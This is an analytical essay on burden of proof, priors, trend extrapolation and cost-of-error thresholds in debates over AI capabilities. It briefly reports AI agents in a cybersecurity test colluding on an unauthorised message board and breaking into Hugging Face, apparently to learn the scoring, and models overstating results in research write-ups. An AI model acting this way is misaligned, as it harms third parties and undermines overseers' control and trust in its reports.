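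Another commenter replied that someone who calls an outcome "unlikely" may still give it more than a 10% chance, and a third warned that people use such words for very different probabilities. The survey shows that most respondents were sceptical, but not how sceptical. The question also had no deadline, so no result from 2026 can strictly prove the majority wrong.

### The results of 2026

The doubters' position on reasoning became much harder to defend in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. By early December, *Quantifying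 the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

Djbinder tested the suspicion that AI is only good at searching for counterexamples, which takes patience more than insight. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, said that OpenAI's proof of it introduces a completely new construction.

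The prediction that larger models would achieve little in abstract reasoning has failed, unless its defenders deny that these systems are larger language models. OpenAI's model made progress on only about 9% of the problems it attempted, but one success would have been enough to refute the prediction.

Marcus had complained about stupid errors as well as missing comprehension, and models still make such errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Some fall is inevitable, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get five independent tries all right only about 86% of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy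 questions in general, because the researchers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested originality in AI research by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about their ability to invent. One task and two models make a small sample, but the experiment does show that success in mathematics does not automatically carry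 over to research where ideas must be tested in expensive, messy experiments.

On agency, doubters started from the view that language models only continue texts. In an exchange about whether bigger models would avoid GPT-3's mistakes, the psychologist Steven Pinker called GPT-3 "fundamentally a text extrapolator". Gwern replied to this kind of view in an appendix to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, arguing that human writing is full of people making plans and carrying them out, so a model that learns to imitate it also learns to act like them. Gwern treated agency as a matter of degree and wrote that "a sufficiently accurate simulation of an agent just is an agent".

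In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to find out how the test was scored.

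The agents pursued a goal through many steps without supervision, which is one sense of agency, and they cooperated. They also found a sub-goal that no one had given them. But OpenAI had set them a hacking test, so the break-in does not show that they had lasting aims of their own. Anyone who still denies that AI systems are agents has to say what these systems lacked.

### Whether scaling did it

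A doubter can accept all of these results and still deny that scaling produced them. In 2020, scaling meant training a bigger network to predict more text. The systems of 2026 also learn by reinforcement and work much longer on each answer. Marcus argued in a later newsletter that the need for such techniques confirmed his 2022 article. He wrote in *Fortune* (2025) that he had always known the early trend could not last.

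Believers in scaling can reply that reinforcement learning and letting models work longer are more things to scale. Even Shojaee and colleagues, who are not enthusiasts, describe "scaling" training data and computing at the time of use as the common theme in efforts to improve models' reasoning. Gwern had speculated in 2020 about combining a huge text-trained network with reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks. Under the strong scaling hypothesis, however, larger networks would be enough once engineers had a suitable design, and a new stage of training is more than that. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often discusses AI, disagree about the more basic question of whether current AI systems are still language models, and one of them thinks they are not.

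The Apple study offers some evidence on this point because it compared pairs of models that differ mainly in their reasoning training. The team gave both models in each pair the same total number of tokens and checked whether any of several attempts succeeded. On an established set of mathematics problems, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models, so the extra training seemed to add little that more attempts could not. The reasoning models did better on harder contest problems and clearly better on medium-sized puzzles, so reinforcement learning did add something for at least some tasks. However, these models date from early 2025, and OpenAI has not released the model that produced its mathematics, so outsiders cannot run the same comparison on it.

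A cleaner test would be to train a model with 2020 methods and 2026 computing power and see what it could do. Developers have little reason to pay for this, because they want the best model they can get and do not care which method produced it.

Doubters also argued that the new kind of scaling could not continue for long. The 2025 forum post quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated that reinforcement learning would need a million times the total training compute of Grok 4, a recent model, to produce an improvement as large as that from one GPT model to the next. Large improvements came in 2026 anyway. Either the estimate was wrong or developers found other ways to improve their models, and the second explanation would support Marcus's position more than Gwern's.

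One of the blog's readers thinks the "meta burden of proof" now lies with the sceptics, who should explain why progress would stop at AI agents, while the companies bear the practical burden of continuing it. In 2020 the believers had to explain why a curve for prediction errors should lead to reasoning. The shift is reasonable on the question of reasoning, because the abilities that doubters once dismissed now exist, but it does not extend to the question of what caused them. Anyone who credits scaling still has to say which changes count as scaling, and anyone who credits new techniques has to say what models cannot do without them. Unless they settle this before the next results arrive, each side will be able to claim those results as evidence for its view too.

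### One record, several verdicts

The word "AGI" causes similar trouble. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. He applied several definitions of AGI to published evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| What the definition counts | Result for the systems of 2024–25 |
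|---|---|
| Beating people at selected tasks | Can pass, if the selection is favourable |
| Replacing people in paid work | Undecided without evidence of broad replacement |
| Depth and breadth of performance, in Google DeepMind's levels | "Emerging", below "Competent" AGI |
| Matching an educated adult across all the main mental abilities | Fails, notably on long-term memory |
| Learning unfamiliar skills efficiently | Fails, with 24% for the best contest entry on puzzles people find easy |

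Aguilera Briones also considered the view that no single definition is possible or desirable, which gives no verdict. He chose and scored the definitions alone, and newer systems might pass more of them. But the disagreement would probably remain if the scores were updated. The mathematical results of 2026 greatly strengthen the case under the first definition, but they provide no evidence about long-term memory and very little about how many jobs AI has replaced.

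A speaker who gets to choose the definition can therefore often decide who has met the burden of proof. The choice can also be worth money. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares the definitions that AI companies use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", while Google defines it as matching them at "most cognitive tasks". Leaked documents show that Microsoft and OpenAI also had a definition under which AGI required $100 billion in profits. A company could meet that definition by selling an existing model to more customers, without making it more capable.

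### Moving the goalposts or repairing the test

Believers often accuse doubters of moving the goalposts by demanding more once a model has met the original demand. Pinker defended something close to this practice, arguing that it makes no sense in science to fix a single benchmark for an empirical question once and for all, because researchers need more sensitive instruments as they learn more. He was surely right that tests need revising, but doubters who may always revise the test can never be proved wrong.

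When someone changes a test during a dispute, it helps to know who changed it and whether the parties had agreed on the test beforehand. A change deserves more trust if the person making it has no stake in the outcome, or if the reason for it would hold whichever side it helped. Lawsen was defending the models, but his objection to the river puzzles easily meets the second condition, because nobody can solve an impossible puzzle and anyone can check the proof of impossibility. His switch from lists of moves to short programs is more doubtful, because he chose the new task after the models had failed the old one. Its results should therefore be considered alongside the Apple team's rather than replace them.

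The last row of the table comes from a harder case. The AI researcher François Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI to measure how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar skills. After some systems beat the first version with large amounts of computing power, its makers introduced a harder one. They did so openly and in advance, with numbered versions, which Aguilera Briones considers exemplary. He also notes that scores on the two versions are not comparable. The makers have a view of intelligence to defend, which is some reason for caution, but they did not alter past scores, so systems that passed the first version are still recorded as having passed it.

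A doubter can sometimes ask for more evidence without moving the goalposts. The 2025 forum post used chess as an analogy in an argument about AI investment. If computers could not play chess competently, that would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, but the fact that they can is not strong evidence for it. The same can be true of any test. A doubter who says in advance that a test is necessary but not sufficient may fairly demand another after a model passes, but one who adds this only afterwards has moved the goalposts.

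Believers also adjust their standards after seeing the results. Aguilera Briones points out that people who say AI already outperforms educated adults tend to choose the tasks after the systems exist. A believer who predicted in 2020 that larger networks would be enough, and who now counts every later technique as scaling, would be doing the same.

The year-long project claim has a date and a test. Suppose that in late 2028 an AI system appears to deliver such a project without help, and a paying client accepts it. If a doubter then finds that the client rewrote half the code, that would be a good reason to reject the result, since the claim ruled out human help from the start. If the doubter instead says that real engineers must also be able to win over a difficult client, that is a new claim, and the believers were still right about the original one.

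## Null hypotheses, base rates and trend lines as starting points

Scientists and forecasters have more precise ways to set a starting point than debaters do. Scientists often begin with a null hypothesis, a claim they keep until the data count strongly against it. Forecasters begin with a probability and adjust it as evidence comes in. Both methods work for claims about AI, but people who disagree about AI choose different null hypotheses or starting probabilities.

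### How a significance test assigns the burden

In a significance test, the null hypothesis usually says that nothing unusual is going on, for example that a drug has no effect or that a model lacks an ability. The researcher calculates the p-value, which is how often results at least as extreme as the actual ones would occur if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 5%, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis, and otherwise it stands. The burden of persuasion therefore lies on whoever wants to reject the null hypothesis, and the threshold acts as the standard of proof. A p-value of 3% means that such results would occur 3% of the time if the null hypothesis were true, not that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true.

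A researcher who rejects a true null hypothesis makes a type I error, and one who keeps a false null hypothesis makes a type II error. If the null hypothesis is that a model lacks an ability, a type I error can lead to a false alarm, in which people act on a false claim that the model has the ability. A type II error can lead to a miss, in which they fail to act on a true one. The 5% threshold limits only type I errors. A test's statistical power is the probability that it will reject a false null hypothesis and so avoid a type II error.

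Suppose evaluators want to know whether a new model can find security flaws in banking software. They give it ten tasks, and their null hypothesis is that it lacks the ability. They expect a model without the ability to succeed on 10% of the tasks by luck, and a model with the ability to succeed on 30%. A model without the ability would succeed on three or more tasks about 7% of the time, but on four or more only 1.3% of the time, so the evaluators need four successes to reject the null hypothesis at the conventional 5% significance level. A model with the ability would reach four only 35% of the time, so the evaluators would miss the ability in 65% of the models that have it.

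If the model succeeds on two tasks, the result is slight evidence that it has the ability, because a model with the ability gets exactly two successes 23% of the time and a model without it 19% of the time. The evaluators can still truthfully report that they found no significant evidence of the ability. With fifty tasks, they would need ten successes for a significant result, and the test would detect the ability 96% of the time if the model had it. A score below ten would be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, because such a score is about 24 times as probable for a model without it as for a model with it.

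They would need fifty different tasks, however, because running ten tasks five times each would mostly produce the same ten results again. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Starting from the opposite null hypothesis

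The evaluators could instead take as their null hypothesis that the model has the ability. They would then be running a rule-out test, which is meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. With ten tasks, they could reject this null hypothesis only if the model scored zero, because a model with the ability scores zero 2.8% of the time and one or less 15% of the time.

| Successes in ten tasks | Null hypothesis: the model lacks the ability | Null hypothesis: the model has the ability |
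|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stands | Falls |
| 1 to 3 | Stands | Stands |
| 4 or more | Falls | Stands |

A score of one, two or three is not enough to reject either null hypothesis, so the result depends on which one is chosen. Such scores occur more than 60% of the time, whether or not the model has the ability. With fifty tasks, the burden of proof no longer matters, because nine or fewer successes are enough to reject the claim that the model has the ability, and ten or more are enough to reject the claim that it lacks it.

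Drug regulators already use the reversed arrangement for generic medicines, requiring the maker to reject the hypothesis that the body absorbs its product too differently from the original. For AI developers, this burden is hard to meet when the available tests are weak, since even a harmless model would pass the ten-task test only 35% of the time.

A rule-out test can also fail because its tasks are too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to put a quick upper bound on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by running the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not find an upper bound without more hard tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and make poor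 choices in an open-ended research task, and the results looked roughly in line with the existing trend. That judgement is reasonable, but it rests partly on the trend, and a strict rule-out test cannot rely on a trend.

### Prior odds in place of a burden

A forecaster does not have to keep or reject anything. Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move a probability, and it is simplest when the probability is written as odds:

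odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a result is 20 times as probable if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. Someone who gave the claim a 1% chance started with odds of 1 to 99 and should now have odds of 20 to 99, or about 17%. Someone who gave it a 50% chance started with odds of 1 to 1 and should now have odds of 20 to 1, or about 95%. The first person still thinks the claim is probably false, even though they both agree on how strong the evidence is.

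In Bayesian terms, a doubter who says "prove it" is starting from a low prior, so the dispute over the burden of proof becomes a dispute over the prior. This is some progress, because a doubter who gives a prior of 1% can be asked why it is not 10%, whereas one who says only "the burden is on you" has given no estimate to question.

With enough evidence, the two would come to agree. A second independent result of the same strength would take the doubter from 17% to 80%, and a third would take them to 99%. But results about AI are seldom independent. If a new model improves on ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for the same reason, the ten scores may provide little more evidence than one. People also disagree about likelihood ratios. Someone who suspects that a model was trained on the answers will think a high score is nearly as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it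 has it. A prior of exactly zero works like a presumption that nobody may rebut, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero.

People usually base their prior for the year-long project claim on the expectation that little will change, the record of past predictions about technology, or the measured trend.

### Nothing much changes

Most things change little over two years, and a forecast of no change is hard to beat. In 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores for the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that always predicted no change.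 Anyone who applies that algorithm to the length of software task that AI can complete will expect it to stay near a work week, and will give the claim about year-long projects a probability of a few per cent at most.

The institute points out that the algorithm did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or things that change slowly. AI has advanced quickly. The tournament's forecasters predicted results on three benchmarks and when AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. They gave low probabilities to what happened, including the gold-medal performance in July 2025.

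| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Four outcomes are a small sample. An event with a 2.3% chance does sometimes happen, so the Olympiad result alone cannot show that the superforecasters reasoned badly. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives a rough measure of how strong the evidence from all four outcomes is. The experts gave the Olympiad gold 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But that assumes the outcomes were independent, and all four depended on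 the same rapid improvement in language models. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. Someone who had trusted both groups equally would then give the experts' view a probability of about 75%, which is not enough to settle the dispute.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The institute also found that the correlations between people's accuracy and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero and not significant. This test is weak because, with so few questions, a person's score depends heavily on luck, which pushes any measured correlation towards zero even if good forecasters see the long-term risks differently. The result gives no reason to prefer the optimists or the pessimists,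 but it does not show that accuracy is irrelevant.

The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would hardly distinguish the two groups.

### The record of past predictions

A forecaster can also ask how often similar predictions came true. This frequency is the base rate, and the similar cases are the reference class. The base rate is useful because it does not depend on how persuasive the current prediction sounds. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A listener who knew only their arguments would have had trouble faulting them, but it took until 1997 for the computer Deep Blue to beat the champion, Garry Kasparov.

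Choosing the reference class is difficult, and the tournament's results show how much depends on it. Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove between 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed about 0.01 million. The year-long project claim could be classed with forecasts about new technology, which would be a reason to discount it, or with forecasts about AI benchmarks since 2022, which have been too cautious.

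Both reference classes are reasonable. AI needs chips, power stations and buildings, as climate technology does, but developers can also improve a model by changing its training, without waiting for a factory. The claim about year-long projects resembles both past claims that a machine would soon do a whole job, which had a poor record for decades, and short extensions of a measured trend. Cotra made one such extension in January 2026, and within two months it looked too low.

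The base rate also depends on whether late successes count. The chess prediction came true 29 years after its deadline, and scoring it as a failure lowers the base rate. Since the claim about year-long projects has a deadline, predictions that came true late should count as failures. People also remember spectacular failures better than dull successes, so a list of predictions compiled from memory makes a poor reference class.

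A forecaster who cannot choose between reference classes can average their base rates. If one class suggests 5% and another 50%, equal weights give 27.5%, but the weights are as open to dispute as the choice of class. It helps to name the class and the reason for choosing it before looking up how its members turned out.

### The trend continues

The most common prior among people who expect rapid progress is that measured growth will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute found some support for this approach in general. An algorithm that extended current trends beat the individual forecasters. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not clearly beat the algorithm.

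For AI, most such forecasts start from METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. As Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports, the team behind the forecast *AI 2027* called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR hires software engineers and other specialists to attempt each task against the clock, typically about four per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI on each task six times and fits a curve that relates success to task length. In the version that METR used until the spring of 2026, with 228 tasks, the curve had this form:

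log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the AI succeeds, *t* is the time the task takes a human, α measures the AI's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). The horizon doubles each time α rises by β, so it grows exponentially if α rises by the same amount each year.

This calculation does not use the models' release dates. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen criticise other parts of the method, but they stress that the exponential growth is therefore an empirical finding, and they do not challenge it. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a specific date. An S-shaped curve, which levels off, is harder to rule out. Its early part looks exponential, so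 small differences in the data produce very different estimates of where it will flatten.

The trend has also sped up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, Faisal reported the latest figure, about 3.6 months (110 days). Starting from a horizon of one work week in November 2026, these doubling times give very different dates for reaching longer horizons.

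| Doubling time | Horizon reaches one person-year | Horizon reaches five person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Early 2030 | Mid-2031 |
| 185 days | Autumn 2029 | End of 2030 |
| 135 days | End of 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| 110 days | Summer 2028 | Spring 2029 |

"The trend continues" can therefore mean several forecasts, and only under the two faster ones would an AI complete even one person-year of work by the deadline. The table is too strict in one respect. The horizon is the project length at which an AI succeeds half the time, whereas the claim about a year-long project requires only one success, so a company could run an AI on many projects and need only one to work. But if models behave as GPT-5 did, an AI that fails at a project once will often fail every time, so repeating the same project would help less than it seems.

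Progress may still be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the interval around that estimate at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of what led to the conclusion. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

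A change of slope is awkward for anyone who uses the trend as a null hypothesis. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, METR looked ahead six months and set aside the possibility of a break in the trend. An earlier assessment had found that, without a dramatic break, the next models were very unlikely to bring certain dangers closer. This approach puts the burden of proof on people who expect sudden change, which is sensible when planning from one model to the next. The later finding about Anthropic shows that the slope can change within a year, though it does not show that METR misjudged those risks.

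### What the trend lines measure

The horizon's accuracy depends on the human completion times used to calculate it. Fithian and Nguyen report that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. He also suggested that stronger engineers may have attempted the harder tasks, though he could not test this without more data from METR. If so, those tasks would take an average engineer longer than the recorded times, and the true trend may be steeper than the one charted.

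Measurement gets harder as models improve, because few tasks are left that they cannot do. METR (2026) reported this problem with the task set it introduced in January, and by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the current pace. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added the much longer tasks that were needed. However, Newsroom America describes the times humans take on these tasks as estimates, so the figure of one work week probably depends more on expert guesses than the early points on the chart did.

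A tenfold increase in the length of tasks an AI can complete does not always reflect the same gain in ability. When Fithian and Nguyen replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and log time with a flexible curve, the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so some of the early growth required little improvement in ability. The curve is close to a straight line for longer tasks, which makes recent growth more informative, at least within the range that METR could test.

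Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI has a unit that always means the same improvement, whereas one more degree Celsius is always the same amount of heat. The measures can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, so they cannot show whether progress is accelerating or stalling. This is a good reason to distrust general statements about "exponential intelligence". It weakens the year-long project claim less, because that claim is about length of work rather than intelligence. For that claim, a forecaster needs only a stable relation between the chart and real projects.

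That relation is the weakest part of the case. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas real clients change their minds. The November update included some work that needs judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that the models did poorly on them.

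Naam's figures from inside the AI companies suggest how large the difference might be. He puts the leading 80%-success horizon in September 2026 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's in-house estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Going from 12 minutes to a person-year takes about thirteen doublings, or four years even at METR's latest pace. But Naam converted scores on another index into METR horizons instead of using direct measurements, and he acknowledges objections to that index. He also considers the objection that some in-house tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at a given length were impossible, no model could reach 80% on them.

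The index Naam converted, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Single benchmarks are poor for following long trends because, as Epoch AI notes, models tend to reach the top of them within one to three years. If one group of models was tested on an old benchmark and a newer one, and another group was tested on the newer benchmark and a harder one, the shared benchmark links all three. A model gets a higher index value by doing better on harder benchmarks. GPT-5 mini, for example, has a value of about 142 and scored 78% on a set of practice problems for an American mathematics contest but only 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder test.

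Mowshowitz reports that on this index too, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The index confirms that the improvement is not confined to METR's tasks, and it reduces the effect of any one test's quirks. It can't be used to estimate when the claim about year-long projects would come true, because no index value corresponds to a year of work. Success on benchmarks also may not carry over to a job, and it did not in Hong's tests of the two models at the top of the index.

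The evidence favours the trend over no change as a starting point for measured software tasks. It does not settle how far to discount the trend for real projects, and a reasonable person could start with a 5% or a 50% probability that the year-long project claim is true. Suppose two such people agree that the trend has an 80% chance of still being on course at the end of 2027, with a horizon of about thirteen work weeks, if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. If the trend is on course, the first person's estimate rises from 5% to 17% and the second's from 50% to 80%. If it is not, their estimates fall to about 1% and 20%. They will still disagree in both cases, and the head of the tax office has to sign her software contract in 2027.

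## Setting the standard of proof by the costs of error

The head of the tax office does not have to wait for the forecasters to agree, because how sure she needs to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Some people who warn about AI use the same idea to assign the burden of proof. They concede that investors should demand proof that a trend such as METR's will last before putting their savings into AI shares, since they would lose money if it stopped. But they think planners should prepare for a disaster caused by AI unless there is proof that the trend will stop, since people who distrust it suffer most if it continues.

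The harm an error would cause should affect how much evidence people require before acting, but not how likely they think a claim is to be true. An investor and an emergency planner could both give a trend in AI capabilities a 30% chance of continuing, and the investor could sensibly keep her money in the bank while the planner stocks up on supplies. The more harm a disaster would do, the lower the probability at which precautions become worthwhile, and simple arithmetic shows how much lower. The harm does not make the disaster more likely.

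### The threshold probability

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Someone who acts on the claim risks a false alarm, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*F*. Someone who does not act risks a miss, at an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is cheaper when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as saying that

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

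The right-hand side is the threshold probability, above which acting on a claim has a lower expected cost than not acting.

| Costs of the two errors | Threshold probability |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| False alarm ten times as bad as a miss | 10/11, or about 91% |
| Miss nine times as bad as a false alarm | 1/10, or 10% |

If the threshold for action is 10%, a doubter who wants to prevent action has to show that the claim is at least 90% likely to be false. In this sense, the burden of proof moves to the doubter when failing to act on a true claim would do great harm.

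Suppose the tax office would lose nine times as much by lacking a cancellation clause it needed as by paying for one it didn't. The clause is then worth including if the year-long project claim has more than a 10% chance of being true. A forecaster who gives the claim a 5% chance would leave the clause out, and one who gives it 50% would insist on it. If the clause were so cheap that lacking it when needed was 49 times as bad as paying for it unnecessarily, the threshold would be 2% and both would want it. If wrongly dismissing the engineers were nine times as bad as wrongly keeping them, the threshold for dismissing them would be 90% and neither forecaster would do it. The forecasters' disagreement affects only decisions whose threshold lies between 5% and 50%.

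The law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in 1968. His rule, as given in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, is to convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + *D*g/*D*i). Here *D*g is how bad it is to acquit a guilty person (a miss), and *D*i is how bad it is to convict an innocent one (a false alarm). This is the same formula in different notation. If the two errors are equally bad, the rule gives the ordinary civil standard. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is about 91%. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) also reaches this figure for a murder trial.

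Kaplan did not want judges to give jurors a numerical threshold for conviction. Telling them to convict at 99.5% would sound like permission to convict one innocent person in 200, and he thought the right figure varies with the crime and even with the defendant. Officials who set rules for AI have less reason to withhold their threshold. If they publish it, critics can ask what costs of error they assumed.

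Blackstone's ten to one compares how bad the two kinds of error are, not how often they occur. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, explains that the number of errors of each kind also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how good the evidence is, which no standard of proof controls. The same applies to AI warnings. Suppose an official acts on any warning that is at least 10% likely to be true. If she considers a hundred warnings that are each 12% likely to be true, she will act on all of them and can expect 88 false alarms and no misses. If each is 8% likely, she will act on none and can expect eight misses. The number of false alarms therefore doesn't show by itself that her threshold is wrong.

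Günther thinks a threshold below 50% is a serious problem in a criminal trial, because a judge would have to declare some defendants guilty despite thinking they were probably innocent. The tax office does not have this problem, because it can include a cancellation clause without declaring that the forecast is true, just as someone can carry an umbrella without declaring that it will rain.

### High stakes and the right costs

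People often say that a momentous claim needs especially strong proof, and judges have said much the same about grave crimes. In *Burden of Proof*, an economic analysis of how strong evidence should be, Kaplow (2012) points out that higher stakes alone do not support this. If wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting it both become ten times as harmful, the formula gives the same threshold. Kaplow compares courts with doctors, who would never use a 50% probability of illness as the threshold for treating every condition. They want to be almost certain before they give a dangerous and expensive cancer treatment, but may recommend a cheap, harmless vitamin on a small chance that it helps. A momentous claim about AI may need more proof or less, depending on whether its importance adds more to the harm of wrongly accepting it or of wrongly rejecting it.

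The formula also gives the wrong answer if *F* and *M* include the wrong things. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that people had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematics in trials. Jellema credits him with a version of the formula that also counts the value of correct verdicts, which Kaplan had left out. Proposals that all treat a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal produce thresholds from 55% to 95%, depending on how they value correct verdicts. In one of them, a true acquittal is worth 0, a true conviction 1, a false acquittal −1 and a false conviction −10.

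Kaplan's formula works with these numbers if each cost is the difference between acting and not acting. Convicting an innocent defendant is 10 worse than acquitting them, so *F* is 10. Acquitting a guilty defendant is 2 worse than convicting them, so *M* is 2. The threshold is then 10/12, or 83%. Günther defends Kaplan's original version by arguing that every correct verdict does justice equally well. That may suit a court concerned only with deserved punishment, but a regulator also has to consider what its action would achieve.

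Anyone who wants to lower the standard of proof because an AI disaster would be terrible also has to show that the proposed precaution would work, which people often overlook. If a safeguard costs 5 and a disaster would cost 100, setting *F* (the cost of acting needlessly) at 5 and *M* (the cost of wrongly failing to act) at 100 gives a threshold of just under 5%. But if the safeguard would prevent only a tenth of the damage, the total cost of a disaster is 95 with the safeguard, including its price, and 100 without it. *M* is then only 5, and the threshold is 50%.

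### When the rule changes what people do

The terms of the tax office's contract will not affect whether AI can complete a year-long project. But if a law about AI sets a standard of proof, developers will know it in advance and plan around it. Kaplow's main argument is that these effects on behavior can matter more than the accuracy of any single decision.

He begins with rules that punish past conduct. Requiring less evidence deters more people from doing harm, but it also leads some people with harmless plans to give them up for fear of a mistaken penalty, which he calls chilling. Suppose the penalty that a harmless person can expect on average rises from 10 to 12. Everyone whose plan was worth between 10 and 12 abandons it, and society loses about 11 for each. If the expected penalty rises from 60 to 62, society loses about 61 for each abandoned plan. The best standard therefore depends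 on how many harmful and harmless plans are close to being abandoned, which is unrelated to the probability that a particular defendant is guilty. Requiring stronger evidence can even lead to more wrongful findings, because weaker deterrence means more crimes, more investigations and more chances to accuse the wrong person.

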